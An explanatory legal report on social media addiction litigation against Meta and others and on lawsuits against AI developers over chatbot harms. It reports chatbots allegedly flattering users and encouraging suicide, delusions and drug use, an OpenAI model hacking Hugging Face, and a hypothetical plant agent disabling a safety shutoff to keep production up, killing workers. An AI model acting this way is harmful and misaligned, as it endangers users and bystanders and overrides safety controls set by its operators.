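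The states changed an important part of the opioid approach. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that 29 states in the federal litigation moved toward trial against Meta under consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's data. They therefore avoided the arguments about public rights that had defeated opioid plaintiffs in Oklahoma and Maryland. New Mexico, which sued separately, made both consumer protection and public nuisance claims.

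Social media companies were easier targets for lawsuits than opioid companies for two reasons. Instagram reaches teenagers directly, so Meta could not blame doctors. Unlike Johnson & Johnson, Meta also keeps control of its product and can change it for every user overnight, so a court can order it to remove the cause of the harm.

### Suing over design instead of posts

The opioid companies had no legal protection like Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what others post. Suppose a 14-year-old develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of extreme diet videos on Instagram. If her parents sue Meta for failing to remove them, they will normally lose, because deciding what to remove is part of publishing.

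Plaintiffs therefore sue over features that Meta built itself, such as the endless feed, autoplaying videos, notifications at 2 a.m. and public like counts. They argue that these features would have kept the girl awake whatever the videos were about. The legal question is whether the duty Meta allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher or as the maker of a product.

An important precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California. The plaintiffs said that a Snapchat filter showing the user's speed, together with the app's system of rewards, encouraged reckless driving. The court let the suit proceed. The claim did not depend on anyone's post, because driving at 120 miles an hour is dangerous even if nobody sees the picture. In 2025 Nevada's supreme court applied similar reasoning to TikTok's allegedly addictive features.

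A federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned differently in 2024, in a case about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video. It held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. That reasoning could also hurt plaintiffs, because the First Amendment protects a company's own expression.

Critics think the distinction is a trick. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) objected to design-defect claims as a way around Section 230, and its follow-up, *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), argued that lawyers had relabeled editorial decisions as product defects. This objection is strong against suits over recommendation algorithms, since choosing which posts to show someone is close to editing. It also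 applies somewhat to suits over endless scrolling, which is hard to resist largely because the posts are interesting. It is much weaker against suits over late-night notifications and like counts.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A young woman known in court as K.G.M. won the first Los Angeles trial, against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, in March 2026. She said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury found both companies liable for harming her mental health and awarded her $6 million. Jurors did not find Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). An appeals court could still overturn it.

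K.G.M. did better than the opioid patients, whose cases almost never reached a jury. Jurors are probably less willing to blame a child for scrolling than an adult for crushing pills. The $6 million award is tiny for Meta and Google, but if 2,000 more plaintiffs each won the same amount, the companies would owe $12 billion.

But one verdict is a poor basis for that kind of estimate, and the companies have avoided a second by settling. YouTube and then TikTok settled with a Florida teenager before a trial planned for July (Stan, 2026, *TikTok settles second addiction case*). In late October, a second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection. Meta then settled (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap followed the next Monday (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Boeing had used the same tactic in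 the crash cases.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico tried its case in two stages. In the first, a jury considered whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 would have stayed off the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. They decided on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

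The state relied heavily on Meta's own documents. In a 2019 test of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram, Meta found that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people the app recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3 percent of Instagram's teenage users showed signs of problematic use in a single week.

In the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. He ruled for the state on August 6, 2026, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can order a factory to stop polluting but can't close it or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid used the same comparison against Meta, treating its platforms as the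 factory, posts and advertisements as the product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

**Public right.** Meta argued that its services were private. Biedscheid replied that the harm spread to public institutions. Teachers described students who checked social media throughout class, and a psychiatrist said that children in crisis slept in hospital hallways while waiting for a bed. He relied on an earlier New Mexico case about a polluted stream. Under that case, depriving a hundred landowners of water doesn't alone make pollution a public nuisance, but killing the fish in a river where everyone has a right to fish does.

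He also held that an injury to public health could be a public nuisance without any damage to a shared resource. He relied mainly on a 1940 ruling that an unskilled person practicing medicine could be a public nuisance. New Mexico's nuisance statute also supported his holding, because it covers anything injurious to public health that affects "any number of citizens".

Maryland's supreme court had rejected very similar reasoning about opioids earlier that year. Justice Booth's worry about restaurant chains applies here too, since obesity also burdens hospitals, and Biedscheid did not explain what would limit claims like New Mexico's. A higher court that shares her worry could reverse him.

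**Shared causation.** Meta pointed out that teenagers use other apps more than its own. In a 2024 survey, 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57 percent used TikTok, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook. New Mexico's children also face poverty, violence and a shortage of mental health care. Biedscheid answered the point about other apps with a California lead paint case, in which the court held that a company can be liable for a nuisance if it was a substantial factor in creating it, even if others contributed. For the children's other hardships, he borrowed the "eggshell plaintiff" rule from injury law, under which someone who carelessly hits a person with fragile bones has to pay for the fractures, although a healthier person might only have been bruised.

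The science is the weakest part of the state's case. One of its experts estimated that 21 percent of the New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The estimate covers all social media, not only Meta's, and it draws on a survey from a single year. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online, and the expert's adjustments for other factors can't fully rule that out. Three experts for Meta testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had weighed all the evidence together, including experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less depressed. He had good reason not to demand definitive proof, because civil plaintiffs generally only have to show that their claims are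 more likely true than not.

### What the judge ordered and what he refused

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, on top of the jury's penalty. Of that, $420 million is for treatment and most of the rest is for screening and prevention. He found no earlier New Mexico case with such a fund, so he cited the Fourth Circuit's 2025 opioid ruling in favor of Huntington and Cabell County. The opioid cases thus gave New Mexico some legal support as well as a model.

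The state had asked for a 15-year plan. Biedscheid allowed five years, because a longer plan would pay for harm that did not exist yet. He also refused to fund new clinics. Other companies' contributions to the harm did not excuse Meta, but he reduced the total to reflect Meta's share of the market.

Section 230 was a bigger obstacle at this stage than it had been before. Biedscheid had held that it did not block the claim, because the state was suing over Meta's features and not over users' posts. But he refused to restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or the recommendation algorithms, because an order about how people see posts might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought it unfair to impose such limits on Meta while its competitors kept the same features, and said legislators should deal with those features.

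Biedscheid restricted notifications and like counts, which he considered the features least connected to content. He left endless scrolling in place, although he found that it helped make the apps "irresistibly compelling" for many users. The design argument therefore got New Mexico past Section 230 but won the state only a partial remedy.

He turned down several other requests:

- Strict age verification, partly because federal law limits the data that companies can collect from children under 13
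- A ban on encrypted messages on Facebook, which few of the state's teenagers use
- An independent safety monitor, because the state's description of the job was too vague

The order also requires Meta to prevent romantic or sexual conversations between its AI chatbots and users under 18. Meta seemed surprised that teenagers misused the chatbots, even though it had told the court at length how they got around its safety tools. Biedscheid considered such misuse foreseeable.

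Meta's obligations last five years. If it appeals and posts a bond, that period stops running until the appeal ends.

### The settlement with 47 states

On August 18, 2026, less than two weeks after the New Mexico order, four states went to trial against Meta in Oakland, California. Gonzalez Rogers would decide the case herself, with a jury to advise her. Eight days later, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The judge approved the deal as a consent judgment the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

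The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists most of the settlement's terms for teenagers. They are broadly similar to what Biedscheid had ordered, and stricter in places.

| Term for users under 18 | New Mexico order | 47-state settlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time limit | 90 hours a month, or about three a day | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
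| Night | No restriction on opening the apps | Apps blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it |
| Notifications | Mostly off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | Off by default at the same times |
| Algorithm | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalized |
| Age checks | Improve current tools and question suspected under-13s | Meet accuracy targets within a year |
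| Oversight | Meta reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor |
| Money | $567 million, plus the $375 million penalty | About $12 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years |

Meta will owe about the last $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent obligations, whether through their own settlements, under a new law, or voluntarily. Meta's limits would then also tighten to one hour a day, with a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

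Spread evenly over ten years, the guaranteed money comes to $1.2 billion a year. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so each annual payment would equal only a little over two days' revenue.

New Mexico won far more per person by going to trial than California did by settling. New Mexico's two awards total $942 million, or about $450 per resident, while California's share of the settlement is $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or roughly $40 to $55 per resident. New Mexico also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate data privacy case. California's money is fairly safe, but New Mexico could lose the $942 million on appeal, as Oklahoma and Baltimore lost their awards in their opioid cases. Texas settled separately with Meta for $1 billion. Florida is still suing and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts", according to Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok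 and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*.

### Paying states to bring in competitors

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argued that teenagers who run into limits on one app move to another, so TikTok and YouTube should adopt the same rules. This is a reasonable point, and Biedscheid had made a similar one when he refused to order strict age checks for Meta alone. It also serves Meta's interests, because competitors would otherwise gain the time that teenagers stop spending on Meta's apps.

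The opioid distributors also offered incentive payments, but those rewarded states for bringing in their own cities and counties. Meta's version rewards states for getting its competitors to accept the same rules, and Keller found no precedent for a company paying officials such a bounty. TikTok's settlement with Alabama a month later is closer to the opioid deal. Alabama gets $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

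Keller objects more broadly that states are using private settlements to get around the First Amendment, which would prevent them from imposing many of these rules by law. Meta can agree to limits on its own business, but the teenagers who lose access to other people's speech never had a chance to object. Keller's objection carries some weight, since Biedscheid refused to order changes to the feed partly because of the First Amendment. But he did order a time limit, so at least one judge thought a court could impose that part of the settlement.

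Other critics think the settlement is too weak. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that it doesn't restrict endless scrolling. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said it relies too much on parents. The auditor can examine Meta's data and internal documents, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, said the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents won't be able to judge for themselves whether the new rules work. The opioid settlements gave the public more information, at least about past conduct, by putting millions of company documents in a public archive.

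### The cases that continue

Meta also got less protection from further lawsuits than the opioid companies, whose deals covered cities and counties as well as states. Under Meta's deal, school districts and individuals can still pursue their claims. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to limit the damage from these suits and that "It won't work". Two months later Meta was back in court in Los Angeles for jury selection.

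School districts may cost the companies more than individuals will, because there are thousands of districts and each can claim for years of spending on its students. The companies settled with the school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, one of the early test plaintiffs. By mid-November 2026, Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok were preparing for another test trial against school districts, and the two sides were arguing over which witnesses could testify (Law360's *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*).

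## What are AI developers being sued for, and what have courts decided?

Some of the lawyers who sued social media companies are now suing AI developers. In October 2024 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed what they call the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, over a Florida boy's conversations with a chatbot. By December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco and nine brought by states. Courts have decided very little so far. The most detailed ruling is a preliminary one by a trial judge in a case that later settled. No suit of this kind appears to have reached a jury.

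| Who is suing | Main allegation | Stage in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users and bereaved families | Chatbots encouraged suicide, delusions or dangerous drug use | The Florida case settled; the San Francisco cases are awaiting trial |
| Victims of violence by users | ChatGPT fed a killer's delusions | Suits continuing in state and federal court |
| Nine states | OpenAI misled the public about safety and misused children's data | Filed in June and October 2026 |
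| Four nonprofits | Developing the most advanced models is an unlawful business practice | Filed in November 2026 |

### Suicide, delusions and medical advice

Adam Raine, a California high school student, was 16 when he died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they made the standard product claims of design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They also alleged that OpenAI already had a safer alternative. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleged that OpenAI blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm. A jury would have to consider that blocking these conversations carries a risk that blocking copyright requests doesn't, because a suicidal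 person who gets cut off may have nobody else to talk to.

By mid-November 2025 seven more plaintiffs had sued, four over a relative's death and three over harm to themselves. They alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to make users psychologically dependent on it. They blamed features including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, round-the-clock availability and a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Their lawyers asked a judge to group these suits with the Raines', a request that OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed, grouping 12 cases in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). His order paused every case until a new judge took over, which probably set the Raines back most because they had sued first.

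Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases. In August he appointed a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Some newer suits are about medical advice. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) describes a suit over the death of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who accidentally overdosed. His parents allege that ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach" and failed to warn him about lethal combinations. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Causation may be simpler to prove in these cases than in the suicide cases, since a wrong dose can kill someone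 who isn't suicidal. But the families object to particular advice, which is harder to describe as a design flaw.

### Violence by users

Stein-Erik Soelberg of Connecticut killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions for weeks. His mother's estate, represented by First County Bank, is suing OpenAI in one of the coordinated San Francisco cases. A separate federal suit on behalf of Soelberg's own estate alleges that OpenAI's design drove a mentally unwell man to violence.

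A jury may treat the two estates differently, because Soelberg's mother was an innocent victim, while his estate is seeking compensation for events in which he killed her. OpenAI argued that the federal suit was too similar to the state one. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue because he doubted that the state case would resolve it, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only that the two suits could proceed at the same time, not whether OpenAI is liable.

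OpenAI also faces claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Those claims raise the same difficulty as the mother's, because a user attacked people who had not used the chatbot.

### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The eight states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compared the eight complaints and found that the main charge was that OpenAI deceived the public, and especially parents, by saying its products were safe when they were not.

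The states cite harms including encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A proposed class action, filed in federal court the day before, makes a similar complaint about data.

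The deception claims are probably stronger where OpenAI said something specific. Courts often dismiss vague praise as ordinary advertising, and they may dismiss the states' complaint that OpenAI called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable" for that reason. An age rating or a pledge of computing power is easier to check against what the company did.

Besides harmful statements by chatbots, the eight suits raise concerns about "rogue" AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and may commit computer crimes that nobody asked for. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 incident in which one of its models hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of such agents. Lawyers have years of practice with claims about addictive design, but a claim like Iowa's is largely untested.

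### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that their technology might someday destroy humanity, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

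The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits list five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better ones) and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

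The nonprofits do not need a client who was injured or killed to bring this kind of claim. But private plaintiffs can sue under the law only if they themselves lost money or property because of the practice, and the companies will surely argue that the nonprofits did not. The nonprofits also have to persuade a judge that building a more capable model is unlawful even if the model has not yet hurt anyone. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

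### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

The 2024 Florida case has produced the most detailed ruling so far. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. The app was then rated suitable for 12-year-olds. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, quit basketball and fell in love with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

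In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage a judge must assume that everything in the complaint is true and decide whether it would amount to a valid claim. Conway let nearly all the claims proceed, including product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because any outrageous conduct had been aimed at Sewell and not at his mother.

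The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because a company is not normally responsible for preventing a stranger's suicide. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for a special duty like the one a hospital owes a patient in its custody. But she found that, if Garcia's allegations were true, the defendants owed an ordinary duty of care because releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

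The claims against Google matter for companies that supply AI models or computing power to others. Google did not make or distribute the app, but Conway accepted two ways in which it might be liable:

- As the maker of a defective component. Garcia alleged that the underlying language model was first built at Google, and that Google took a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app.
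- For aiding and abetting. Google's own employees had studied the dangers of such models, which could show that it knew the product was defective. It also provided cloud services tailored to Character Technologies' needs.

Both theories depend on unusually close ties. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. A developer that sells thousands of businesses the same access to its model would be harder to sue on these theories, because Conway distinguished Google's tailored help from services that anyone can use.

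The case settled before trial, so Garcia never had to prove her allegations. Other judges don't have to follow Conway's order. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope", though he also thought such suits might overwhelm the AI industry.

### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

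Strict product liability applies only to products. The older legal definition covers tangible things like cars and chairs, and courts have generally refused to extend it to ideas. For example, judges rejected product liability claims that the stories in *Dungeons & Dragons* books and violent video games had led to a death or a stabbing.

Conway distinguished the app's design from its content. She relied partly on a 2022 Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver argued that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim did not concern any idea expressed in the app. Conway similarly treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide in Garcia's case as content. Garcia's design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did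 not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

This distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's words, but badly for mannerisms. Character.AI's chatbots stuttered, produced sounds like "Uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. Those are design choices, but they consist entirely of words. Conway also wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". If other judges accept that reasoning, plaintiffs could blame almost any harmful sentence on the design that allowed it, and the distinction would exclude very few claims.

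The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges in a suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times over three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The family says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to deepen engagement in this way. A defective design is difficult to prove here because their evidence is mostly what ChatGPT told him, and a book with the same passages would not be a defective product.

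OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). This position is reasonable because ChatGPT writes a different answer for each user, somewhat as a consultant does, and users don't receive a copy of ChatGPT itself. In 2023, a California state judge considered Facebook more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over particular features of social media apps. The families can reply that OpenAI supplies much the same model to hundreds of millions of people, and mass distribution is one of the usual reasons for strict liability. Schulman does not appear to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

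If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, which also applies to services. But they would have to prove carelessness, and they could no longer rely on California's rule that the maker must justify its design.

### Is its output protected speech?

The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment barred all of the claims, because users have a right to receive what a chatbot tells them. Conway held that a company can assert its customers' rights, much as a beer seller was once allowed to challenge a law that kept young men from buying its beer. But the defendants still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech.

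The defendants compared the chatbot's output with dialogue in video games and posts on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway objected that they had not explained what made the output similar. Speech expresses something, and she doubted that a language model's output does. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She did not rule that the output isn't speech, and she could have revisited the question later in the case.

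The free-speech group FIRE complained in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that Conway's analysis was cursory and that courts had rejected similar claims about other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar criticism. The critics have found a real weakness. Barrett's question was about the rights of the company doing the choosing, but Conway had just accepted that listeners have rights of their own, and a reader can learn from a text whether or not a human chose each word.

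An AI developer could also answer Barrett's question by showing that its staff deliberately trained the chatbot to have certain values and manners. That might well make the output expressive, but it would also help the plaintiffs, because a company that claims a chatbot's words as its own expression will struggle to argue that it didn't intend them.

Even a clear ruling that chatbot output is speech would leave many claims standing. A missing age check has little to do with speech. The states are mostly suing over OpenAI's own statements to customers, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The claims most at risk are those that depend on what a chatbot told an adult. (Section 230 has mattered less here than in the social media cases, because a chatbot's answers come mainly from the company's own model and not from other users. Conway's order doesn't discuss it.)

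### Does a suicide or a crime break the causal chain?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own decision, which cut off anyone else's liability, though they have made exceptions. Conway's ruling on duty helps plaintiffs, but she did not decide whether Sewell's suicide broke the chain of causation. She noted that a failure-to-warn claim would fail if the plaintiff never read the warnings or already knew the risks. Garcia had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers, which was enough for that claim to continue.

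OpenAI gave its fullest answer on causation in a November 2025 court filing in the Raine case. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. The chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). He had also told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

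OpenAI's stronger argument is that he had suicidal thoughts earlier. His parents have to show that he would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently, and his long history of such thoughts makes that harder to prove. That history doesn't defeat the claim, because a company can be liable for making an existing danger worse.

The 100 referrals are more ambiguous. They suggest that OpenAI had built in some protection and that ChatGPT often responded as it should. But they also suggest that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and let the conversations continue, which would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

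Violence against others adds another human decision to the chain of causation. Soelberg's mother did not use ChatGPT to plan anything, and her son chose to kill her. Under the modern approach, her estate's claim depends largely on whether OpenAI could have foreseen that a chatbot that affirms users' beliefs would sometimes make a delusional person violent. The companies' best argument is probably that millions of people with mental illnesses use chatbots and hardly any of them kill anyone. The estate can cite the chats in response if they show Soelberg growing more paranoid about his mother while ChatGPT agreed with him.

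### Must a developer warn others about a dangerous user?

People generally have no duty to protect someone from another person's violence unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, which California's supreme court decided in 1976. A patient had told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later did. The court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning that person.

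No court appears to have decided whether *Tarasoff* applies to AI developers. Conway's order doesn't settle the question, because she ruled on the risk the app created for its own users. Some plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff*. If ChatGPT's design made Soelberg more dangerous, OpenAI helped create the risk, and the ordinary duty of care might cover his mother. A court would have to answer the question in a case where a chatbot did nothing to encourage an attack, but the company could have seen from the user's messages that one was coming.

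The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. Many people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a therapist, and some companies scan conversations for threats, so they may know as much as a therapist would. But a therapist has professional training and a few dozen patients, while ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025. If a monitoring system wrongly reported one in 10,000 of them each week, OpenAI would send the police 70,000 false alarms a week, many about people writing fiction or venting. A court could avoid most of these false alarms by limiting any duty to report threats to cases where an employee had read the user's messages and concluded that the threat was real.

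## Which parts of the Boeing and opioid cases carry over to AI?

A fatal accident involving an AI system could lead to lawsuits much like the ones Boeing faced. If a chatbot did a little harm to each of millions of users, governments would probably have to sue over the public costs, as they did over opioids. The table compares AI cases with both precedents.

| Feature | Boeing | Opioids | AI developers |
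| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiable victims | 346 people | Very many, often with other causes of addiction | Clear after an accident, unclear when a small risk affects millions |
| A defect that can be shown | One sensor, visible in the design | Claims mostly about marketing and shipping | Usually only by testing the model |
| A single responsible firm | Boeing took sole responsibility | Dozens of makers, distributors and pharmacies | Often a developer, a firm that adapts the model and an operator |
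| A duty fixed by law | Aviation safety rules | Controlled Substances Act | Mostly the general duty of care |
| Records of what the firm knew | Test reports and staff messages | Sales emails and a federal shipment database | Chat logs and safety tests, which the companies hold |
| Causation | Flight data pointed to MCAS | Statistics, with doctors and dealers in between | Anything from a logged command to a small statistical rise |
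| Type of plaintiff | Families | Mainly governments | Both |
| Ability to pay | Boeing could pay | The biggest firms could, but Purdue, Mallinckrodt and Endo went bankrupt | Giants could pay most claims, but small firms might not |

The AI column varies so much because companies use the same models for very different jobs. Three invented cases cover most of the range.

### An AI agent disables a safety control

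A chemical company puts an AI agent in charge of a plant and tells it to keep production up. A developer trained the agent's model, and an engineering firm adapted it to run the equipment. When an automatic shutoff keeps stopping a reactor because the pressure is too high, the agent disables the shutoff. The reactor bursts and kills five workers.

This is close to the Boeing cases. The families know who died and what they have lost. The developer and the engineering firm owed reasonable care to people the agent could foreseeably hurt. The plant's log records the agent's command, and the pressure readings show that the shutoff would have prevented the explosion. No criminal or prescribing doctor comes between the agent and the deaths. Workers' compensation laws generally prevent families from suing the employer, so they have a strong reason to sue the developer and the engineering firm. The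 families still have to prove a defect or carelessness and show which company was responsible.

### Proving a defect in a trained model

Unlike MCAS, a trained model has no written rules that an expert could search for a flaw such as reliance on a single sensor. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and an expert is unlikely to find the ones that made the agent disable the shutoff. Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but these don't explain what a model will actually do. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that tying one design choice to one harmful output takes a lot of expertise and money, and ideally access to the company's systems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and design-defect claims are harder to make in such cases, and that courts could instead hold developers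 liable without proof of fault.

In *Untangling AI Liability*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey reply that courts often don't need to look inside the model. A court can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective, and neither question depends on how the system reached its decision. Abraham seems to have changed his view. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan counts him among the most influential scholars who had earlier warned that technical disputes about self-driving cars would overwhelm traditional tort law.

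Mark Geistfeld gives a similar answer. He leads a project on AI liability at the American Law Institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes the Restatements. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), he suggested that an AI agent doing a person's job could perhaps be held to the standard of a reasonable person. Jurors can't look inside a human operator's head either, but they could easily decide that an operator who disabled a shutoff to keep production up was careless.

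The families' experts could make a stronger case by testing the agent. Suppose they build a simulation of the plant, run the agent in it 1,000 times, and find that it disables the shutoff in 40 runs. That shows a dangerous tendency even if nobody can explain it. They then add a software lock that keeps the agent from changing safety settings, and the number falls to zero. The lock is a safer alternative design, much like the second sensor on the 737 MAX, and it would have saved the workers.

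The families would have a harder time if they blamed the model's training. They would have to show that better training would probably have prevented this accident, not just made accidents rarer. If retraining cuts the 40 failures to 4, it prevents 90 percent of them, so the workers would probably have lived. If it cuts them only to 25, it prevents 37.5 percent, and the families fall short of the usual standard of proof, even if the developer was careless not to retrain the model. The families would also need the exact version of the model that ran the plant, which the developer may have replaced. They probably couldn't afford to train a safer model themselves, so they might have to rely on comparisons with other companies' models.

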